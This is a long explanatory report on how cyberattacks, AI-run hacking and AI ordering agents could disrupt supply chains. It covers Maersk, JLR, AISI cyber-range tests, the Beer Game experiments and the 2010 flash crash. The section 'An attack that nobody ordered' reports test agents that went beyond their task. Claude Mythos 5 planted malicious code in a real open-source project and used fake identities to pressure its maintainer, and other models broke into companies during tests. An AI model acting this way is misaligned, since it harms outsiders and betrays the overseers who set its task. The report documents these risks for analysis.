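Other ports also stayed open. Maersk shared ships with a rival, MSC, whose 53 terminals could still load and unload them, according to FreightWaves' *Maersk still sorting through Petya aftermath*. Kuehne + Nagel, a large freight company, was accepting Maersk bookings again the day after the attack. Maersk's chief commercial officer, Vincent Clerc, doubted that the disruption was big enough to affect global trade. Maersk carried one in seven of the world's shipping containers, but it was a chokepoint only for customers who couldn't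 switch carriers.

Stocks could cover a delay of a few days at a port, but few firms keep enough to last five weeks. JLR's stoppage inconvenienced people buying Range Rovers, but it would therefore have killed people if the company had made something they couldn't go five weeks without, such as insulin.

### If several chokepoints stopped at once

Most of these protections depend on other firms still working. Suppose five ports each handle 20 per cent of a region's goods, and each can handle a quarter more in an emergency.

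| Ports stopped | Normal capacity lost | Extra goods the other ports can handle | Goods left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 50% |

Losing one port causes no shortage, but losing two leaves a quarter of the goods on the quay. The second stoppage does more damage because more goods then need another port and fewer ports can take them.

Recovery teams can run short in the same way, because few countries have many like those that helped Maersk and JLR. Maersk brought in the consulting firm Deloitte and flew in its own IT staff from around the world. JLR had help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency, the FBI, and the security firms Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks.

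Suppose a team takes ten days to rebuild a firm's computer systems, as at Maersk, and each firm's customers have seven days of stock. If one firm stops, its customers go without for three days. If four firms stop on the same day and each has its own team, the shortages add up to 12 days. But if the four firms share one team that rebuilds their systems one after another, the firms return after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. Their customers go without for 3, 13, 23 and 33 days, or 72 in total.

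Four times as many stopped firms would then cause 24 times as much shortage. Dividing the team's time equally would be even worse, because all four firms would return on day 40 and the shortage would total 132 days. A government would do better to decide in advance which firms to help first, although those helped last are unlikely to welcome the decision.

Assuming that four firms would share a single team is too pessimistic for a rich country. NotPetya hit several multinationals at once, and they recovered in parallel, though FedEx's European business was still doing some of its work by hand six weeks later. If 40 critical firms stopped on the same day, a long queue for help would be much more likely.

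### What an AI-run attack would change

Using AI only to make such attacks faster would change little. NotPetya was fairly simple software that followed fixed instructions, and it already spread through Maersk in minutes, far faster than people could disconnect the network.

The attack on JLR is a better guide than NotPetya to what AI could add. The attackers got in, stayed hidden for months and prepared to lock the backups. Skilled people can do this to only a few companies at a time. AI agents can already carry out whole break-ins on simulated networks. If they could do the same against well-defended companies, one group could prepare dozens of attacks and launch them on the same day. Some victims would then have to wait for a recovery team.

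AI could also choose targets more carefully than NotPetya, which spread wherever network connections led. An attacker who understood a supply chain could hit a firm and its substitutes together, so that having several suppliers would no longer protect a buyer. UK Export Finance didn't know JLR's suppliers well enough to direct money to them, but much of the information about who supplies whom is for sale. The database that Crosignani and colleagues used lists almost a million business relationships, and an AI system could search it for firms that many others depend on.

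The fourfold multiple from NotPetya might not apply to such an attack, because in 2017 most suppliers still worked and banks could lend. Some customers survived by borrowing. If an attack also stopped the banks, customers like these would have to cut production and jobs, and the losses could pass on to their own customers.

Some protections don't depend on how clever the attacker is. The server in Ghana survived because it was disconnected, and even superhuman software can't wipe a disk it can't reach. Maersk had that offline copy by luck, but any company can make them deliberately, as long as it checks that they are clean and practises using them. Goods in a warehouse are also safe from hackers, provided that staff can find and retrieve them without computers. Paper records still work, but only while a company employs enough people who know the job, so a port that had automated its cranes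 and dismissed their operators could not have done what Maersk's staff did.

AI could also help with recovery. Much of Maersk's rebuild was reinstalling the same software on thousands of machines, a task well suited to automation. JLR restarted in controlled phases, and checking that attackers have gone may be harder to speed up. But if AI cut the rebuilding time in the example of four firms from ten days to five, the total shortage would fall from 72 days to 24, even with a single team.

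## What AI attackers and defenders could do by late 2026

The attack on JLR needed skilled people who could stay hidden in a network for months. By late 2026 AI could do much of that work on test networks, and it had begun to do some of it in real attacks. The same models also find flaws for defenders. But attackers can use a flaw until somebody installs the patch, and a faulty patch can also stop a company's computers.

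### A spying campaign that AI mostly ran

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had caught spies using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, which targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers got into only a few of their targets. They were after information, so no port or factory stopped. Anthropic ended the campaign by closing the attackers' accounts.

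Many security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) left out the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would have let outsiders check its account. Anthropic also sells AI, so it could benefit from reporting that its AI is capable. The headline percentage measures how much of the work AI did, which is weak evidence of how hard that work was. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check them.

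Security firms, rather than an AI company, documented a later case. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker breached nine Mexican government bodies, using Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of material from the operation, and another firm, Dragos, analysed the part aimed at a water utility in *AI in the Breach*. Both firms sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest too, but together the cases make it hard to argue that AI-run break-ins happen only in laboratories.

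### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The best measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI concluded that the model could attack such networks on its own once it had access to them. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version did better and completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

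AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but on 1 December AISI announced that two had.

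| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended office network) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
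| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI told the models to take control of the research part of the network and left them to work out how. They did original security research along the way, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, though it could still fail sometimes.

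The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The network had automatic protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. One standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first, although they still had no login details, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

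The absence of defenders may matter most. A median run would have given a security team more than 15 hours to notice something odd and cut the connection. But an attack that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would be over by 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, and many companies have nobody on duty during those hours.

AISI regards the results as a minimum because the models could do better with a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

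Results on real systems are more mixed. The testing firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges built on real systems, and it solved 86, or 38 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, solved 34 (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

Safeguards work only while a model stays on its developer's computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It thinks open-weight models with abilities like Astra's may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Anthropic could stop the 2025 spies by closing their accounts, but this wouldn't work against attackers running a model on their own machines.

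### Ports, power, food and factories

Zero Energy is most relevant to companies that can't deliver anything without their office computers. Maersk's terminals closed even though nobody had damaged the cranes. An attacker who took over a port's booking system or a food distributor's ordering system could stop deliveries in the same way, and the models succeeded on this kind of network. At $168 a run, one attempt against each of 1,000 companies would cost $168,000. The success rate would be lower against real companies, but even a low rate could produce more victims than the available recovery teams could help at once.

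Cutting off power or water, or wrecking machinery, is harder. Small industrial computers run the pumps and valves, often on a separate network, and an attacker has to understand the physical process as well as the software. Help Net Security describes this engineering knowledge as the scarce ingredient. The security firm Waterfall counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. But AI can read manuals and technical drawings, so engineering knowledge may not stay scarce for long.

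There is much less evidence on industrial systems than on offices. Claude Mythos Preview's first failure on Cooling Tower revealed little about its industrial skill, because it got stuck in the office part of the range. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that AI can sometimes complete the whole attack in a simulation.

In the Mexican case, Claude identified without prompting that one system at the water utility was connected to the plant and might be a critical target. The attacker tried to get from the office network to the plant's controls and failed. Dragos found that AI had greatly sped up the use of known industrial attack methods but had not produced new ones, as WaterWorld reports in *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

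The security firm Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems. It judged the three best models' plans workable in about 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 36 per cent for the best open-weight model. However, Frenos supplied the information about each system, and the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have (Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*), so plans judged workable may still fail in a real attack.

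In August 2026 the FBI and other American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written malware against industrial controllers in energy, water and agriculture. The agencies called this an active threat and said that AI had sharply reduced the time and expertise needed for such attacks, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware*.

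Attacking old equipment can take almost no expertise. In October 2026 hackers switched fridges and freezers to defrost in about 700 French supermarkets. Most of the controllers were obsolete models that no longer received security updates. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* describes one shop in Normandy that had its fridges running again the same day, but threw out €3,000 worth of food and expected to need almost a week to restock. The failures were correlated because shops from rival chains had the same old controllers.

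### An attack that nobody ordered

In all those cases, a person had decided to attack somebody. In July 2026, during a routine test at AISI, AI agents took action against real people or organisations outside the test without anyone having decided to attack them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI counted 19 actions against outsiders across ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

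In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour started on 25 July. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its security alert on 28 July and found no resulting harm.

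This counts as misalignment because AISI had asked the agents to solve a puzzle on a simulated network, not to deceive anyone. AISI accepts some of the blame. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and faulty instructions in some runs made the puzzle look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. In its first analysis, AISI couldn't establish how far the model believed it was acting in a fictional test.

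Malicious code in shared software can do far more damage than a break-in at one company. Thousands of firms may build the same open-source component into their products, and they would all install the bad code with the next update. NotPetya got into Maersk in much the same way, through a tax program. AISI says that several of the attempts failed only narrowly, and that alert people stopped them rather than any technical barrier. Maintainers of open-source projects are often volunteers, and an AI can invent fake colleagues to wear them down much faster than a person can.

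OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed further incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

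These incidents may be less independent than they look. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports that configuration mistakes at one testing firm, Irregular, could explain how some of the models got out. All of the incidents also involved models that someone had told to hack something. An agent that orders stock for a supermarket has no such instruction, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

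### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

A company can use the same abilities on its own software, and it has some advantages over an attacker because it has the full code, can search before release, and nobody is trying to block its access. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser (Wired-Gov, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, 2026). In its pilot, a British project that uses AI to check government code found hundreds of possible problems (techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*). When AISI used several models to test its own research platform, one of them found, for less than £150, a serious weakness that routine checks would probably have missed.

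But engineers have to write and test a repair for each flaw discovered, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Publishing the repair also alerts attackers to the flaw. The NCSC had already warned that attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time further. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with such flaws within hours.

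Being nearly up to date isn't enough. Suppose a company has 100 systems, each with a 99 per cent chance of receiving a repair before an attacker arrives. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is still open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Raising the figure for each system to 99.9 per cent cuts the risk to under 10 per cent. (An attacker who gets into one system still has to reach the others, so internal barriers of the kind Maersk lacked would reduce the harm.)

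Safeguards on AI models can hinder defenders too. When an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the people responding to the attack couldn't use leading models, according to a security specialist quoted by ITPro. OpenAI has since widened its scheme for giving trusted defenders access. This is sensible, but it will help only defenders who know about the scheme and have staff who can use it.

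### The CrowdStrike update and the outages of November 2026

Installing repairs quickly also carries risk. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Such updates help its software recognise new attacks, so CrowdStrike sent them to all customers at once instead of testing them on a small group first. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not start up to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 and took about five days to recover.

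Fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers crashed, but the damage was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals. This correlated failure was far larger than the one in the French supermarkets.

Releasing updates in stages limits this risk. If a million computers need a security update, a supplier can send it to 10,000 of them and wait a day. A faulty update would then crash 10,000 computers instead of a million. But if the update is sound, the other 990,000 have stayed open to attack for an extra day. As AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner, that delay becomes more dangerous, and suppliers will be tempted to skip it.

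The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026 raised fears that this was already happening. First, Microsoft's email and office services failed for about a day, in 74 countries and territories according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Canadian hospitals lost their email, and a British trade union reported a "serious impact" on health care. On the 13th, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures the next day.

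No evidence linked these outages to one another or to a cyberattack. The American government said so, as did Microsoft, JPMorgan, Apple and Marriott, and Microsoft added that AI had not caused its failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). (Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, but KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* treats this as a separate event.)

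One chief executive told the Los Angeles Times, in *'It's not fine'* (2026), that so many independent failures in a week were statistically improbable. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought a common cause very unlikely but would not rule it out. Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher, calculated that it was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). But a week that bad should occur about once in 13 years even if nothing connects the failures.

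Hurried repairs explain at most part of the November outages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on repairs to PHP, a programming language used by many websites, after AI had helped to find serious flaws in it (Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*). The FAA's trouble began with a routine router replacement. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. The CrowdStrike failure is therefore much better evidence that an urgent security update can stop many organisations at once. The November outages mainly show that many people depend on a few companies and that most services came back within a day or so.

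### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The NCSC's annual review, published in November 2026, found that none of the AI use the agency saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible, and that most successful attackers still exploited familiar weaknesses, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. If so, ordinary precautions such as strong logins and prompt updates should still stop most attacks. But the review only covers the year to the end of August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. By then, AISI had not yet seen the Astra models devise new techniques for themselves on Zero Energy.

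In October 2025 Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, predicted a "painful correction" for the large part of the economy that can't use AI to defend itself, followed by a far better situation overall (The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*). His colleague Paul Chichester, the director of operations, stresses that AI already finds flaws before attackers do (Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). Both may be right about organisations like their own, which have specialists and early access to the best models.

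A large bank or software company could well end up safer. It can have AI search its code every night, test the fixes automatically, and pay people to watch the network at weekends. It can also replace old systems and, over time, buy or write software designed to rule out whole types of flaw. An attacker's AI would then be looking for flaws that the company's AI had missed.

AI that finds unknown flaws is of little use, however, to a small water company that hasn't dealt with the known ones. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department. Between September 2023 and May 2024, inspectors found basic security violations, such as unchanged default passwords, at more than 70 per cent of the systems they checked, as Hammer notes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. The manufacturers of some old equipment no longer fix flaws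 in it at all.

The NCSC recommends disconnecting equipment that its owners can't update or monitor. This works even against a superhuman attacker, but a town that disconnects its pumps may have to hire people to look after them. Hammer points out that remote connections can let two people run a plant that once needed six.

Cyberattacks have so far done less damage than these weaknesses might suggest. Hammer finds that none has blacked out the American grid or sent contaminated water to an American tap. When hackers took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, the staff disconnected it and ran the station by hand. An attack on one small utility also affects only one area.

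This protection depends partly on attackers having too little time or skill to attack thousands of small targets. AI agents could remove that limit, and many utilities use the same equipment. The hackers who reached Aliquippa compromised at least 75 controllers of one make across the country, 34 of them in water systems. For the next few years, attackers will probably gain more against small utilities and old equipment, while the best-staffed companies have a reasonable chance of keeping up, though they will still depend on the utilities for water and power.

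## AI agents running a supply chain: the Beer Game experiment

Shelves can also go empty without an attack or a computer failure if firms order badly. AI can now do the ordering, and the most detailed evidence on what would happen if it placed every order comes from a classroom exercise, the Beer Game.

### How one extra case becomes 81

Business schools have used the Beer Game since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, which pass beer down a line to customers. Each week every player decides how many cases to order from the next firm up the line, and the factory decides how many to make. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to one another. An order takes time to reach the supplier, and the beer takes about two more weeks to arrive. The team tries to minimise its total cost, which is typically 50 cents a week for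 each case in stock and $1 for each case a buyer is still waiting for.

The usual result is the bullwhip effect. Suppose every firm has been ordering 4 cases a week and keeps two weeks' stock, which is 8 cases. Customers then start buying 5. The retailer orders 5 to replace what it sold, plus 2 to raise its stock from 8 cases to 10. The wholesaler sees an order for 7, assumes that 7 is the new normal, and does the same sum. (To keep the example short, orders here travel up the line within the week.)

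| Firm | Cases it was asked for | Extra for two weeks' stock | Cases it orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Wholesaler | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Distributor | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Factory | 31 | 54 | 85 |

Each firm triples the change it sees, so one extra case sold to customers becomes 81 extra cases at the factory. The following week, customers still buy 5 cases. The retailer cuts its order from 7 to 5, so the wholesaler orders only 1, and the distributor and the factory then order nothing.

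Each firm in this example treats its customer's restocking as real demand, so orders grow too large even though nobody panicked or made a mistake in arithmetic. If all four firms could see that shoppers wanted 5 cases, each would add only 2 for stock, and the orders would be 7, 9, 11 and 13. Human players also tend to forget the beer already on its way, so they order it twice.

### AI agents against student teams

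In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents. They compared the agents with 12 teams of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people, who had played under the same conditions. Earlier research found that students play the Beer Game about as well as professional managers.

| Players (20-week game) | Average cost, no help | Average cost with help |
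|---|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $2,171 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $652 |

For the last three models, "help" meant a spending limit and a view of what customers were buying that week. GPT-4o mini, an older model, instead got five weeks of customer demand with an analysis of how much it varied. The best setup cost 80 per cent less than the student average. It used a model small enough to run on a laptop. (The paper's detailed results label this model Qwen2.5 3B instead.)

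A few student teams with very high costs account for much of that gap. Long and colleagues excluded one team that ran up $208,920, but four of the other 11 still spent more than $4,700 each. The median team spent $1,735, and the best spent $695.50, close to the AI's best average. GPT-5 mini without help averaged costs a third below the student average but above the median team's. Comparing it with the median team slightly disadvantages the AI, because its average includes its own bad games. The safest conclusion is that good AI agents avoid the very high costs that human teams often run up, and play about as well as the best humans.

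Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70 per cent, and both models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), an earlier article on the same project, reported a best saving of 67 per cent. Long and colleagues wrote in its summary that the newest models "overcame the bullwhip effect", but their later work is much more cautious.

### The same game, thirty times

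The same AI model can run up very different costs when it replays the same game. In a 25-week version, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 over 30 games with identical customers and instructions, but its worst game cost $8,644. Llama 4 Maverick's worst game cost $8,912, more than twice its average. A firm that put either model in charge could not tell in advance whether its costs would be near the average or more than double it.

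Long and colleagues call the underlying problem **agent bullwhip**. Unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which happens within a single game, it appears only when the same game is repeated. It occurs when differences between runs grow as orders move up the supply chain, or over time at the same firm. The measure of the first kind is the variance across runs of a firm's order in a given week, divided by the same variance for the firm it supplies. A ratio above 1 means that the chain is amplifying the agents' inconsistency.

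With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and factory's differed enormously. The differences between runs also grew as the weeks passed.

The same thing happened when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in customer demand weren't the cause. The worked example suggests that an unneeded order from the retailer grows as it moves up the chain, just as an order reflecting real demand would. If customers keep buying 4 cases but the retailer's agent orders 5 one week for no good reason, the firms above it order 7, 13 and 31.

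Firms can reduce the ordinary bullwhip effect by adjusting their forecasts slowly, but this helps less against errors that the agents introduce. Long and colleagues prove this in a simplified mathematical model. Suppose each firm gives the latest order a weight of only 10 per cent in its forecast and aims for two weeks' stock, and that customer demand and each agent's errors have the same variance. At the factory, demand contributes at least 4.3 times that variance to orders, while the four agents' errors together contribute at least 15 times. The model allows negative orders, which no real firm can place, so it is a better guide to the pattern than to the exact size of the effect.

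### Why asking a hundred times did not help

A common remedy for an inconsistent model is to ask it the same question many times and use the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers per order and then with 100. Orders still varied widely between runs, and extreme orders still occurred.

Taking a vote among a model's answers works when the model is usually right and its mistakes differ. But these agents often made the same mistakes, overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring beer in transit. If 60 per cent of a model's answers contain the same mistake, a vote among 100 of them will be wrong about 97 per cent of the time.

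That explains why the orders stayed bad. They also stayed inconsistent, because voting shrinks the random differences without removing them. Whatever is left enters the next firm's order, and the delays and restocking magnify it again.

Two other remedies did work. One was a spending limit, which stopped an agent from spending more than twice total customer demand over the game. The other was further training, in which the researchers had the model play many games with invented customers, compared the costs, and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than others made in the same position.

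| Qwen-3 4B (25-week game) | Average cost | Variation between runs | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Further training | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

(The variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.)

Both remedies would be harder to use outside a game. Setting the limit requires a rough estimate of customer demand. A limit of twice normal demand would be too low for a pharmacy chain if an epidemic tripled demand. The successful training used one model for all four firms, so it learned from every position in the chain. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the results were worse than with no training. Real supply chains consist of separate companies, which rarely want their suppliers to see their costs.

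### Other experiments with AI buyers and sellers

The bullwhip effect also occurs with stronger models. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the Beer Game with random customer demand and found it with both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models' orders varied less than people's, with a median variance of about 14 for GPT-5 and 12 for DeepSeek-R1, against 20 and 31 in two groups of human players.

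When Jiang and colleagues gave the stronger model to only one firm, whether the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that firm's costs fell but the whole chain's costs rose. The stronger agent acted more skilfully, but on bad information, because it still received distorted orders and still undercounted goods in transit. Companies won't all upgrade at once, and each will judge its new system by its own accounts, so they may not notice the higher costs elsewhere in the chain.

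Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple fixed rule that sets each firm's stock target from a moving average of recent sales, and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. A company worried about erratic orders might therefore do better to let a formula set order quantities and use AI for the exceptions.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much information agents should share. Jiang and colleagues found that showing every firm the others' stocks and unfilled orders made orders steadier in every team. Long and colleagues found that sharing such figures helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, while sharing current customer demand helped every model they tried. The studies used different models, instructions and demand patterns, so a firm would have to test the effects of sharing information on its own system.

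An agent's attitude to risk also affects how much it amplifies orders. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) told some agents to prioritise safe stock levels, some to accept shortages, and others to balance the two. The cautious agents amplified orders most and the balanced ones least. So a manager who responds to a shortage by telling the ordering system never to run out again could make the next shortage more likely for everyone else.

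AI agents performed better as competing sellers in the same study. Two agents supplying a market settled within ten rounds near the output that economic theory predicts. Three agents with different costs were less steady but stayed around the predicted levels. The sellers' goods reached the market immediately, which suggests that delays and hidden demand cause much of the trouble in the Beer Game.

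### How much ordering firms have handed over

None of these experiments involved a real warehouse. Long and colleagues say that most companies using language models in supply chains give them narrow tasks, such as forecasting demand or working out when to restock. Capgemini's *Will agentic AI finally deliver the promise of an autonomous supply chain?* says fully autonomous supply chains have been "a distant ambition" for decades. Capgemini sells consulting on this subject, so it has little reason to understate its clients' progress.

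There seem to be no good public figures on how many firms let AI place orders without human approval. Ordinary software has long reordered stock by fixed rules, and a firm could replace those rules with an AI agent without customers or regulators noticing. The danger of a supply chain made up entirely of AI agents is, for now, mostly a prediction.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets began letting machines place orders much earlier. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4 per cent when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes, then rebounded almost as fast, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official report by the futures and share regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

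Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account of what happened:

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
- **2:45 p.m.** The contract had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and buyers' standing orders were below 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then stopped trading in it for five seconds.
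- **By 3:08 p.m.** The contract had risen 6.4 per cent from its low, and most shares were back at sensible prices. In the meantime, over 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.

The selling program resembled the wholesaler in the Beer Game. The program's rule made sense only if high trading volume meant there were plenty of willing buyers. But fast automated traders were reselling contracts they had just bought, which raised the volume and led the program to sell more.

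CME Group (2010), which runs the market for these contracts, disputed the fund's role. It said that the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had its own reputation to defend, but its figures are consistent with the official account. The fund could have used up most of the willing buyers early on, so that other people's selling caused the rest of the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC, concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

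Prosecutors later blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. The CFTC found that these fake orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders and contributed to the imbalance. But he cancelled them at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the trading millisecond by millisecond and thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash, as Fortune (2016) reports. He was sentenced to a year of home detention in 2020, after helping the government catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

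Experts argued for years about the 36-minute crash, but regulators acted before they agreed. In June 2010 they introduced a pause in trading for any large company's shares that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In May 2012 they approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a moving price band, as the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains. Trading in all American shares now also stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, unless the market is about to close. At 20 per cent, trading stops until the next day. A fall as deep as the one in 2010 would trigger the first of these halts.

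### Why goods are harder to put right than shares

The flash crash ended quickly because almost nothing physical had happened, so five seconds was enough time for buyers to return. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and every company whose shares had briefly sold for a penny was still in business at 3 o'clock.

Lost production can take months to make up. Suppose a factory that makes parts for hospital pumps closes for three weeks because its orders have stopped, as the distributor's did in the worked example. If it can run 10 per cent above its normal rate when orders return, it will need 30 weeks to replace the lost output, and a hospital whose pump breaks in the meantime will have to wait. Producing too much is also costly, particularly with fresh food or medicines that expire.

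Pausing orders can also cause shortages. Investors keep their shares when a stock exchange halts trading, but a supermarket that stops ordering runs down its stock because customers keep buying.

Goods move more slowly than shares, which gives people time to question a strange order. Nobody could have worked out what was happening to share prices on 6 May 2010 in 13 minutes, but a factory manager who gets an order for 31 cases instead of 4 has time to phone the distributor and ask why. This helps only as long as somebody reads the orders and knows what a normal one looks like.

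### Better agents, or the same agent everywhere

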